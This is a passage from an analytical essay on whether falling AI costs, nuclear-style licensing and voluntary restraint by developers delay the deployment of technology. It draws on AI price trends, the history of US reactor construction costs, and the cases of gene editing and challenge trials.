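The estimates differ largely because they measure different buyers' prices. The first two follow a buyer who always switches to a more efficient model. The other two describe a market in which many people keep paying for older or more expensive models, whose list prices seldom change. The faster rates are more relevant to when an ability first becomes affordable, since that depends mostly on the cheapest adequate supplier. They probably overstate the fall in price somewhat, because small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work.

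The evidence on falling prices is thinnest for long practical tasks, where AI may be worth the most. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that prices fell 4.7-fold a year, but they had only 13 data points and their uncertainty interval includes no fall. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task. Zhu's result doesn't refute Epoch AI's thirteenfold figure, because its token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and its series covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. But Zhu also found no fall in the price per token from January to July 2026, which is a stronger reason to doubt that prices will keep falling.

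Whether the decline continues depends on its causes. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, a further 1.4-fold fall to cheaper hardware, and much of the rest to competition among sellers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes algorithmic improvements such as distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, and training that shortens a model's reasoning. For example, reaching 27 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark took about 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Because GPT-5.2 cost more per token, the total cost fell roughly threefold.

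The article replied to Toby Ord, who argues that recent training methods work mainly by letting models think for longer, which adds a lasting cost to every use. Epoch AI accepts that the cost is real when an ability is new but doubts that it lasts. If costs kept falling at the fastest rates, a $50,000 task would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI also concedes that the decline could slow. Models below some size may not work well as agents however developers train them, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle.

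The cost of building models is falling as well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale and compared their scores with their training computation. They estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though the plausible range runs from no fall to fiftyfold because the method relies on only three families of models. This decline affects v, because the cheaper it is to reproduce last year's best model, the sooner competitors offer one and the smaller the premium anyone will pay for the original. The rate itself does not belong in the formula, which concerns the cost of use.

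### Chips, power and grid connections

AI prices can fall only if providers have enough machines to meet demand. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors, now accounts for 63 percent of the cost of AI chip components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. More expensive electricity would therefore add little to the total cost, but a data centre cannot run without a grid connection. The International Energy Agency expects delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland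 far exceed what the local grids can support.

These limits have slowed the growth of capacity but haven't stopped it. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run agents has grown faster because newer chips suit the work better. It rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), though Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. Epoch AI calculates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once if they all used frontier models. With cheap models, the upper bound is nearly 2 billion, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

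Demand has been growing even faster in some places. Zhang and colleagues report that traffic on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. One fast-growing marketplace does not represent the whole industry, but such growth could absorb new capacity as quickly as manufacturers supply it. A shortage could also explain why Zhu's index stopped falling in early 2026.

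A chip shortage affects who uses the best models more than whether anyone does. When chips are scarce, sellers serve the customers who pay most, and the others use smaller models or wait. A shortage may also lead a developer to keep a model that needs a lot of computing for its own research, where an hour of computing may be worth more than any customer would pay. But even if chip production stopped completely, prices would not stay fixed permanently. Better algorithms alone would continue to cut the computation per task about threefold a year at the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate, which is enough to remove a hundredfold cost barrier in a little over four years.

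Money could run short before chips or power do. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. In August, using Anthropic as a case study, it judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier computing. Prices might also be low only because investors are covering losses, but this effect seems small for Anthropic. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion that quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Prices about 3 percent higher would have covered the loss if customers had bought as much.

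### Whether buyers settle for good enough

Falling costs will not bring a capability to market if nobody wants it, and AI buyers might settle for less than the best, as airlines did. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an essay from a neuroscience software company, argues that a great deal of useful work needs an adequate model applied thousands of times rather than the most capable one available. If most work is like that, v will shrink for each new frontier model, and the barrier will last longer than the fall in costs suggests.

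Some evidence weakly supports this view. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. Businesses that use no AI have turned down cheap models as well as expensive ones, so their reasons probably have little to do with the price of frontier models. The McKinsey figure counts the companies that see an effect on profit but does not measure the size of that effect. If that share stays flat for years, however, buyers will have less reason to pay for better models.

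Sellers are also betting that buyers want cheaper models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo, an open-weight model Amazon released on 1 December, passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. Which model is the better buy depends on what a failure costs. If Opus costs $10 a task and Ergo $1, then at those pass rates a hundred tasks cost $1,000 with Opus and leave 15 failures, while with Ergo they cost $100 and leave 35. Ergo saves $900 but adds 20 failures, so it is the better choice only if finding and repairing a failure costs less than $45, or 27 minutes of work by an engineer paid $100 an hour.

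The calculation changes if a computer can check the results, because the buyer can then send all hundred tasks to Ergo and only the 35 failures to Opus, for a total of $450. Cheap models would handle most of the tasks in such a market, but someone would still have to sell the expensive one.

The best test of the argument so far is what buyers do when they can switch easily. On OpenRouter they change models by editing one line of code, and Zhang and colleagues found that they do so quickly. A frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96 percent within a year, although the model itself has not changed and its price seldom does. Newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of what it loses. An advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a model's share of use about fifteenfold, while doubling the price cuts it by less than 40 percent.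 (The second figure may be too low, because expensive models can have merits that the data miss.)

Buyers used most of the savings to get better models or related improvements, such as faster answers. They could have cut the price they paid per token by about 71 percent a year if they had kept the same quality, but the average price they paid fell by only 17 percent.

The results vary by task and partly support the good-enough argument. A frontier model's share of use halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, where people converse with invented characters. In translation, its share does not decline. Translators on this marketplace seem to have found a model that suits them and stopped looking. But programming makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies. OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch, and the study leaves out large companies with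 negotiated contracts, which probably change models more slowly.

Revenue also suggests that customers prefer frontier models. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion was about twelve times that of a year earlier, although its quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms, several of which sell cheaper open-weight models, earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, even though it puts the best open-weight models only about four months behind the frontier. Revenue overstates the preference for quality, because a model at a tenth of the price needs ten times the use to earn as much, and because some Western customers avoid Chinese suppliers for reasons unrelated to quality. Still, the revenue that funds the next frontier model comes largely from customers who chose a frontier model over a cheaper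 one.

### What cost can delay

Cost already creates a small deployment gap because releasing a model is expensive. Zhang and colleagues model a market in which each release carries a fixed cost for testing, safety work and preparing the servers. A company in this market waits until its unreleased model is enough of an improvement to justify that cost, so a higher cost means a longer wait. Competition currently keeps the wait short. The four leading models they examined each faced between 48 and 74 comparable releases from rivals while on sale, more than one every two weeks.

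Delays are longer for tasks that need enormous amounts of computation, and they could grow from one generation to the next. Suppose that a task at the frontier of 2026 costs $1,000, that buyers will pay $10, and that the cost of a given task falls tenfold a year. The task becomes affordable in 2028. If launch costs rise threefold a year, the equivalent task at the frontier of 2027 costs $3,000 and becomes affordable in mid-2029. Affordable AI then takes nearly 18 months to advance as far as the frontier does in a year, or two years if launch costs rise tenfold a year. In both cases, it keeps improving but falls further behind. The lag grows more slowly if buyers will pay more for each new generation, and OpenRouter's customers evidently will.

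In the meantime, the expensive version is available to anyone who can pay. Most households can't afford $1,000 for an answer, but a drug company, a bank or an army can. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best models may become concentrated among users with large budgets. Cost is therefore a poor safeguard against misuse by rich organisations, and on most current estimates it delays misuse by everyone else by a few years at most.

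The American ban on overland supersonic flight is now 53 years old. A hundredfold price barrier would last that long only if the cost of a given ability fell by no more than about 8 percent a year. The lowest rate in Zhu's confidence interval is about 10 percent, and every central estimate is at least four times as fast.

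## Licensing that raises costs: nuclear power

Price barriers to AI fall as computers and algorithms improve, but regulators can maintain them by adding costs as fast as engineers remove them. The usual example is nuclear power in the United States, which federal law never banned. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated the industry, forecast that reactors would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. As AI Impacts notes, they have supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s. No company started building a new reactor for more than thirty years after 1978.

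Researchers disagree about how much of this shortfall licensing caused. If licensing caused most of it, a licensing system for AI models might hold back deployed AI without a ban. If utilities would have stopped ordering reactors anyway, the case is much weaker evidence of what regulators can do.

### From licence to cost

For most of the industry's history, a company needed two licences from the federal regulator, which since 1975 has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A construction permit let it start pouring concrete, often before engineers had finished the detailed design. It had to obtain an operating licence years later, when the plant was nearly complete and most of the money had been spent. Opponents could contest both at hearings, which often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*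 (2026).

The rules could change between the two licences. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC issued requirements that applied to plants already under construction. Builders often had to tear out finished work and redo it, as Liu explains in the Harvard seminar *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*.

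Rework is expensive, and the delay adds interest because the builder has borrowed billions of dollars and has no electricity to sell yet. Suppose the builder spends $5 billion on labour, materials and equipment, spread evenly over the construction period. With interest, the total on completion would be as follows.

| Interest rate | Built in 5 years | Built in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $5.4 billion | $5.8 billion |
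| 8% | $6.1 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 12% | $6.7 billion | $9.3 billion |

American utilities often paid interest of 12 percent or more in the early 1980s, though part of that compensated lenders for inflation. China's state-owned nuclear companies pay 3 to 4 percent, according to Liu. A slow builder with expensive loans therefore pays over 70 percent more than a fast builder with cheap ones for an identical plant. If the slow builder's $9.3 billion plant then waits a year for its operating licence, interest adds another $1.1 billion.

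As costs rose, utilities ordered fewer reactors, so builders got less practice. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, argues that from about 1970 regulation and public opposition interrupted the normal fall in costs in this way. Korzekwa adds that regulators take the blame when something they approved goes wrong, get little credit when it goes well, and answer to nobody for refusing something good. They therefore have more reason to add requirements than to remove them.

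All of this raised the compliance cost (C) in the condition for deployment. The higher cost could stop orders because the value to buyers (V) had a low ceiling. Reactors produce the same electricity as coal or gas plants, so no utility would pay much more for it. Builders assemble large reactors on site, so compliance costs also recurred at each location. An AI developer, by contrast, could spread the cost of a single licence over all its customers.

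### The radiation rule

The most criticised single requirement concerns routine exposure to radiation. The NRC sets maximum doses for workers and the public, but operators must also keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* defines what is reasonable as depending partly on economic considerations.

ALARA follows from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that no dose is safe. If the model is right, every reduction in exposure prevents some harm, and the only reason to stop is that the next reduction costs too much.

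To decide when that point comes, the NRC uses a dollar value for radiation dose, which its guidance sets at about $5,200 per person-rem avoided. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, roughly what an average American absorbs from all sources in a year and a half. Suppose extra shielding would spare workers 100 person-rem over the life of a plant, a benefit worth $520,000. The plant can do without the shielding if it costs $1 million, but leaving it out is no longer reasonable if a cheaper manufacturing method cuts the price to $400,000.

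Critics such as the engineer Jack Devanney object that requirements under such a rule rise whenever costs fall. If reactors became much cheaper than coal plants, they argue, regulators would conclude that operators could afford more protection, and the cost advantage would disappear. The example supports a weaker claim. Cheaper shielding leads to more shielding, but cheaper turbines or concrete would leave the calculation unchanged. For ALARA to absorb every saving, officials would have to treat whatever a plant can afford as reasonable. The NRC has partly admitted that this happens. In its July 2026 proposal to abolish ALARA, it complains of "excessive subjectivity" that leads to overly cautious assessments and inconsistent enforcement.

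In the same document, the NRC estimates that its whole package of radiation reforms would save industry $9.53 million a year. Even if power plants received all of it, that would be about $100,000 per U.S. reactor, and a large reactor sells several hundred million dollars' worth of electricity a year. The estimate omits benefits that the agency could not quantify. Existing plants have already paid for their shielding, so new designs may gain more. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects few changes at large existing plants but thinks that companies developing smaller reactors could move faster. Still, ALARA seems unlikely to explain why some plants cost billions of dollars more than planned, and requirements about accidents and construction quality probably mattered far more.

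### Seven countries and a dispute about the data

The broadest comparison of construction costs comes from Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, who in 2016 published figures for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, 58 percent of all those built. They used overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. The Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group where two of them worked, calls the United States an outlier in its summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries and fell continuously in South Korea. The group concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive.

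Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that the overnight costs of American plants rose from roughly $1,000 a kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for later plants. Construction took 40 to 60 months for plants completed in the 1960s and routinely took 150 to 200 months by the end of the 1970s.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that leaving out interest hides one of the main costs of slow construction. The South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and no outsider had audited them. The French figures omitted €10 billion of engineering and other costs. The early American reactors, whose falling costs made the record look better, were too small and too different to be much of a guide to later ones. They also argued that the original paper's own graphs showed costs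 rising everywhere except South Korea in the period that mattered.

In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that their critics had confused the trend in actual costs with the gap between a plant's estimated and final cost. This does not answer the complaint about the Korean data, on which the claim of falling costs largely depends. But nobody in the exchange denied that costs rose far more in the United States than elsewhere, and an explanation based on American regulation depends on that difference.

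### France, where the rules stayed stable

France is close to a control case because one state-owned utility, Électricité de France, built 58 reactors in standard series, with stable regulation and almost no effective public opposition. Grubler (2012), in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, reconstructed the costs from the utility's annual spending and the official construction dates.

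| Series | Reactors | Built | Average construction time | Cost per kilowatt, in 1998 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 (900 MW) | 6 | 1971–1979 | 63 months | 4,900 |
| CP1 (900 MW) | 18 | 1974–1985 | 65 months | 5,500 |
| CP2 (900 MW) | 10 | 1976–1987 | 67 months | 6,500 |
| P4 (1,300 MW) | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 months | 6,900 |
| P'4 (1,300 MW) | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 months | 8,400 |
| N4 (1,500 MW) | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 months | 11,000–13,300 |

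Costs more than doubled even in these favourable conditions. Grubler attributes only a small part of the increase to safety improvements and most of it to design changes made for other reasons. The utility wanted larger reactors, manufacturers wanted more French equipment in them, and the state's nuclear research agency wanted technological leadership.

*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used better data, which the French national auditor had just published, and found that costs rose by 3.76 percent a year, compared with 8.97 percent in Grubler's estimates. Over fifteen years, the lower rate multiplies costs by 1.7 and the higher one by 3.6. The auditor's figures are the ones with the missing €10 billion, but an omission spread evenly over the reactors would affect the level of costs more than their growth. The paper also found that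 costs fell as the utility built more reactors of the same type, and that reactors with better safety records had cost more. Safety therefore seems to have contributed more to the French increase than Grubler allowed.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, estimate that overnight construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France between the 1960s and 2000s. If whatever raised French costs also raised American costs, a further rise of perhaps three- to fivefold remains to be explained. Interest cannot explain it, because overnight costs exclude interest. Regulation can explain some of it, but France also had one builder and a handful of designs, while American utilities ordered reactors from several manufacturers and had nearly every plant customised.

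### What drove up American costs

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to separate the causes of rising costs. It begins with 107 American plants, where the cost per kilowatt more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Industry forecasts usually assume that costs will fall by a few percent with each doubling. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs examined, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

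This counts against the last step in the licensing argument, that fewer orders meant less learning, because costs were already rising while orders were plentiful. Liu found only limited learning in China too, where companies have built dozens of reactors under a supportive government. More orders might have helped American builders, but probably only if they had stopped changing the design.

Eash-Gates and colleagues then divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering services, site supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the increase, although the reactor model stayed the same. A 1988 government database lists the causes as a growing number of safety rules, constant redesign to satisfy them, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and the low morale that resulted. This evidence is consistent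 with licensing raising costs indirectly, but it does not show how much each cause contributed.

They examined the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. They attributed about 30 percent of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures that slowed work on site. About another 30 percent came from research and development, mainly a new design whose free-standing steel shell was five times thicker. Much of the rest came from construction crews performing worse for reasons other than regulatory requirements. In one survey, workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, and they blamed over a quarter of the lost time on missing materials and tools.

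The 30 percent figure probably underestimates regulation's share for this building, because safety was also one of the new design's aims. It may not apply to the rest of the plant, since the containment building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the total. Either way, it is hard to reconcile with Korzekwa's statement that safety oversight made American plants ten times more expensive, which attributes the entire increase to one cause.

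Some plants avoided most of the cost increase under the same national rules. St Lucie 2 in Florida was under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and its owner still finished it in six years for about $3,100 a kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to the Breakthrough Institute. Good management could evidently offset much of the cost added by regulation.

Bad management could also ruin a project after the licensing system had improved. Since 1989 the NRC has offered a combined licence that covers both construction and operation. Georgia Power and its partners received one in 2012 for two reactors at the Vogtle plant, which they expected to cost $14 billion. The reactors took 11 years and cost $35 billion, or about $15 per watt of capacity, according to *How China overtook the US in nuclear vitality*. Regulation contributed, because a 2009 rule on aircraft impacts forced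 the manufacturer, Westinghouse, to redesign the outer building. But the builders also started before the detailed design was complete, and crews at Vogtle and its sister project, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the rate in industry guidelines. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Even the Cato Institute, a think tank generally hostile to regulation, blames recent Western overruns on a mixture of regulation, design choices and mismanagement.

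### Demand, interest and opposition

Orders for nuclear plants stopped because of slower growth in electricity demand as well as cost. Until 1973, American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year, enough to double in a decade. After that year's oil crisis, growth fell to between 2 and 3 percent. At 2.5 percent, consumption rises by only 28 percent in ten years, so utilities that had ordered plants for a doubled market needed only about a quarter of the extra capacity. High interest rates made it even more expensive to keep building plants that were not yet needed.

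The timing supports this explanation. Koomey and colleagues note that utilities made 40 percent of their nuclear cancellations before the Three Mile Island accident and placed their last orders of the century in 1978, the year before it. The accident then made matters much worse for plants already under construction, whose costs "went through the roof", according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. These plants made up about a third of the eventual American fleet.

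Public opposition worked partly through the licensing system. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required evacuation plans for the area around each plant. The county and state governments refused to take part in the evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York. Its owner had spent about $6 billion on the reactor, which was finished but never entered commercial service. Without the licence requirement, opponents would have had much less power to stop it.

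Slower demand growth was probably enough to end the ordering boom of the early 1970s. Regulation and poor construction management better explain why utilities did not return to nuclear power when they needed new plants in later decades. By then, many could build gas-fired plants quickly and cheaply. Licensing helped keep nuclear power off the market for decades, but weak demand and the availability of a good substitute also contributed a great deal.

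### Why liability did not stop reactors

A nuclear accident can cause damage far beyond the value of the plant, so expected liability (L) might have stopped the industry before compliance costs did. Congress prevented this with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, after manufacturers warned they would not build reactors without protection. Operators bought all the private insurance they could get, which was $60 million at the time, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Victims of a single accident could recover no more than the combined $560 million.

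Congress later replaced the government's share with a pool that reactor owners would fill after an accident. An operator now carries $500 million of insurance for each site, and owners would contribute up to about $166 million for each of their reactors, bringing the total to around $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress would have to decide who pays. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has already exceeded $60 billion.

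The act therefore kept L low and predictable while the NRC's requirements raised C, and for reactors the rise in C had the larger effect. The case is evidence about what licensing can do, but it provides little evidence about whether liability alone could hold a technology back.

### A national limit

American rules did not stop other countries from building reactors. South Korea began by importing large foreign designs and later developed its own, with one utility designing, building and operating them all. Liu and colleagues found that construction costs in China halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. China had 58 operating reactors in 2024, and a reactor there typically takes five to six years to build, about half as long as in France or the United States.

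Liu and colleagues credit stable regulation, cheap state finance, standard designs and, above all, the replacement of imported parts with Chinese ones, some of which cost half as much. The figures deserve some caution because no independent audits exist. Liu and colleagues relied on news reports, yearbooks and environmental assessments, and at least one project, Taishan, overran its budget by about 70 percent. But errors of that size cannot explain the difference from American costs. In April 2025 the Chinese government approved ten reactors with an expected total cost of $27 billion, or $2.7 billion each, according to Energy Connects' *China Approves 10 New Reactors in Nuclear Power Ramp-Up* (2025). Each reactor at Vogtle cost $17.5 billion. China spent a record 161 billion yuan ($23.6 billion) on nuclear construction in 2025, according to Caixin's *China’s Nuclear Power Investment Hits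 Record in 2025* (2026).

Countries that import a reactor design cannot easily reproduce its low cost. Liu estimates that a Chinese reactor costs about $2 a watt in China and twice that in Pakistan. American customers gained even less from China's low costs, because nobody can send electricity across the Pacific. A country could therefore limit nuclear power for decades without losing customers to foreign suppliers. By contrast, people can use a foreign AI model over the internet within minutes of its release, unless their government blocks it.

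### Reform since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. It set a goal of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. McDermott links the policy to surging electricity demand from data centres and AI, and the NRC cites global competition in AI as one reason for urgent action.

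The order said the radiation rules "produce irrational results", such as requiring protection against doses below natural levels, the American Institute of Physics reported. The Department of Energy dropped ALARA for its own facilities in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On 1 July the NRC proposed dropping it for the plants it licenses. The NRC's dose limits would not change, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), but below those limits operators would follow fixed steps that become stricter as doses approach the limit.

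The NRC kept the linear no-threshold model, from which ALARA follows. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* treats this as a contradiction, because an agency that accepts that every dose carries some risk has no scientific reason to stop reducing doses. The NRC could answer that the model shows only that small doses carry some risk, and that regulators must still decide how much to spend on avoiding it.

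On the same day, the agency proposed a much broader overhaul of reactor licensing. The proposal runs to 553 pages and may be the most consequential in a generation, according to Patel (2026) in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. As far as public announcements show, both July proposals are still pending in early December 2026.

Smaller changes came in the autumn. On 22 October the NRC announced the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. The change lets applicants rely on test data from reactors that the Energy and War departments have already authorised (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). A week later it finished a rule intended to complete most contested hearings in about a year, partly by starting them before its staff complete their technical review. In November it announced that its independent safety committee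 would focus on novel designs and other significant safety questions (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

These rules should shorten the wait for a licence. They will do much less about slow concrete work, missing tools or designs that change during construction. They can also be reversed, and a serious accident could bring back stricter requirements while new reactors were still being built.

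Data centre operators have meanwhile become the customers that the industry lacked, willing to sign long contracts and pay extra for reliable power. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy electricity for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019. Its owner, Constellation, hopes to restart it in 2027. Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, with a restart planned for 2029. In Michigan, the NRC cleared the Palisades plant to receive fuel in August 2025, but its owner, Holtec, missed its target of restarting by the end of that year. The three plants have a combined capacity of about 2.2 gigawatts, and restarting them avoids most of the construction that made new reactors expensive.

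Most new reactors are still only planned. Amazon and Google have backed companies that design small ones, and in October 2025 the US government and the owners of Westinghouse announced a programme to build at least $80 billion worth of large ones. The two units at Vogtle, which entered service in 2023 and 2024, are the only large reactors that American companies have started and finished this century. To reach 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, the United States would need to complete about twelve reactors of that size every year.

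## Voluntary restraint by scientists and AI companies

American utilities stopped ordering reactors because new plants were no longer profitable. Other technologies might have been profitable but stayed off the market because the few people who could sell them chose not to. These cases meet the condition for deployment, V > R + C + L, but the developer holds back anyway. The usual reason is blame, a cost that the inequality leaves out. A company whose product causes harm can lose the trust of customers, employees and politicians even if no court makes it pay damages. Some developers also do not want to cause the harm.

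Voluntary restraint needs no laws or inspectors, so it can begin immediately. Its weakness is that each developer's decision depends on what the others do.

### How one release can undo restraint

Suppose two companies have each built the same risky product. If only one releases it, that company gains 6 units of new business but suffers 8 units of blame, so it ends up 2 units worse off. The company that holds back loses 4 units of business. If both release it, neither wins customers from the other, and each suffers only 2 units of blame, because the public divides its anger between them and has started to get used to the product.

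| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A −4, B −2 |
| A releases | A −2, B −4 | A −2, B −2 |

While B holds back, A loses 2 units by releasing. Once B has released, A gains 2 units by releasing too, since its result improves from −4 to −2. Both companies were better off when neither had released, but neither can restore that situation by withdrawing alone.

A company benefits from releasing first if the business it gains outweighs the blame it suffers. Once a rival has released, the company benefits from following if the business it would otherwise lose outweighs the blame for going second. A start-up with little reputation to lose is hurt less by blame, so it may go first when an established company would not.

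Restraint is also less likely to last when more developers are capable of releasing. If each has a 2 percent chance of releasing in any year, the chance that all of them hold back for ten years is 55 percent with three developers but only 2 percent with twenty. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the member most optimistic about the results makes the decision, and is also the most likely to be wrong.

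A first release does not always lead others to follow. If the first mover takes few customers from others, c is small, and if the punishment is severe, b′ can exceed b. Both were true of the best-known breach of a scientific norm this century, He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited babies.

### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. It became practical after 2012, when researchers showed that CRISPR-Cas9, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, was cheap and easy to use. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society had broadly agreed to it. The declaration was not binding, though many countries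 already had laws against the practice. In the same month the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such editing.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited in his laboratory. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent transmission from fathers by washing the sperm. The editing therefore exposed the girls to an unknown risk for very little benefit.

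Other scientists condemned the experiment within days, and the university dismissed He Jiankui. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) and punished two colleagues. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. Anyone considering a second attempt now faced a clearer and heavier penalty than He Jiankui had. Nobody had lost business to him either, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose one without it. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing and none that expressly allowed it. By the end of 2025 no other team had announced such a birth.

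He was also a marginal figure, which probably made the norm easier to defend. A breach by someone prominent can weaken a norm. Climate scientists long avoided publishing on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. After the influential atmospheric scientist Paul Crutzen wrote a paper on the subject in 2006, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years, according to Korzekwa.

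Since 2025 several companies have set out to make heritable editing respectable. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised about $30 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and says it will first study whether the technique can be safe. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, and Bootstrap Bio have similar aims. In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy responded to the renewed interest by calling for a ten-year moratorium. The companies have money and lawyers, which He lacked, and they can look for a country with permissive rules. Demand is still their weak point as long as embryo testing can achieve most of what editing would. Demand could rise sharply if editing ever offered traits such as greater height or intelligence, because parents who declined might then worry about their children falling behind. That would raise c in the game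 above for the first time.

### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose volunteers to a disease to study it or test a vaccine. In an ordinary vaccine trial, they have to wait for participants to catch the disease by chance. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people in their COVID-19 trial and based their main result on 170 cases. In the later British challenge trial, 53 percent of the volunteers became infected. At that rate, a trial with 50 vaccinated and 50 unvaccinated volunteers would produce about 26 infections in the unvaccinated group within a few weeks, and about three in the vaccinated group if the vaccine prevented 90 percent of infections.

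Korzekwa estimates that challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month earlier, saving many thousands of lives and billions or trillions of dollars. Yet researchers have seldom run such trials. Korzekwa counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, compared with some 6,000 clinical trials of treatments and vaccines for COVID-19 alone.

Challenge trials have stayed rare because ethics committees, which have to approve medical research, are reluctant to let doctors make healthy people ill, especially when no reliable treatment exists. The committees became cautious because early experiments, many of them on people who had not freely consented, angered the public. Korzekwa thinks that if Pfizer had defied regulators and medical ethics by infecting volunteers, it would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived.

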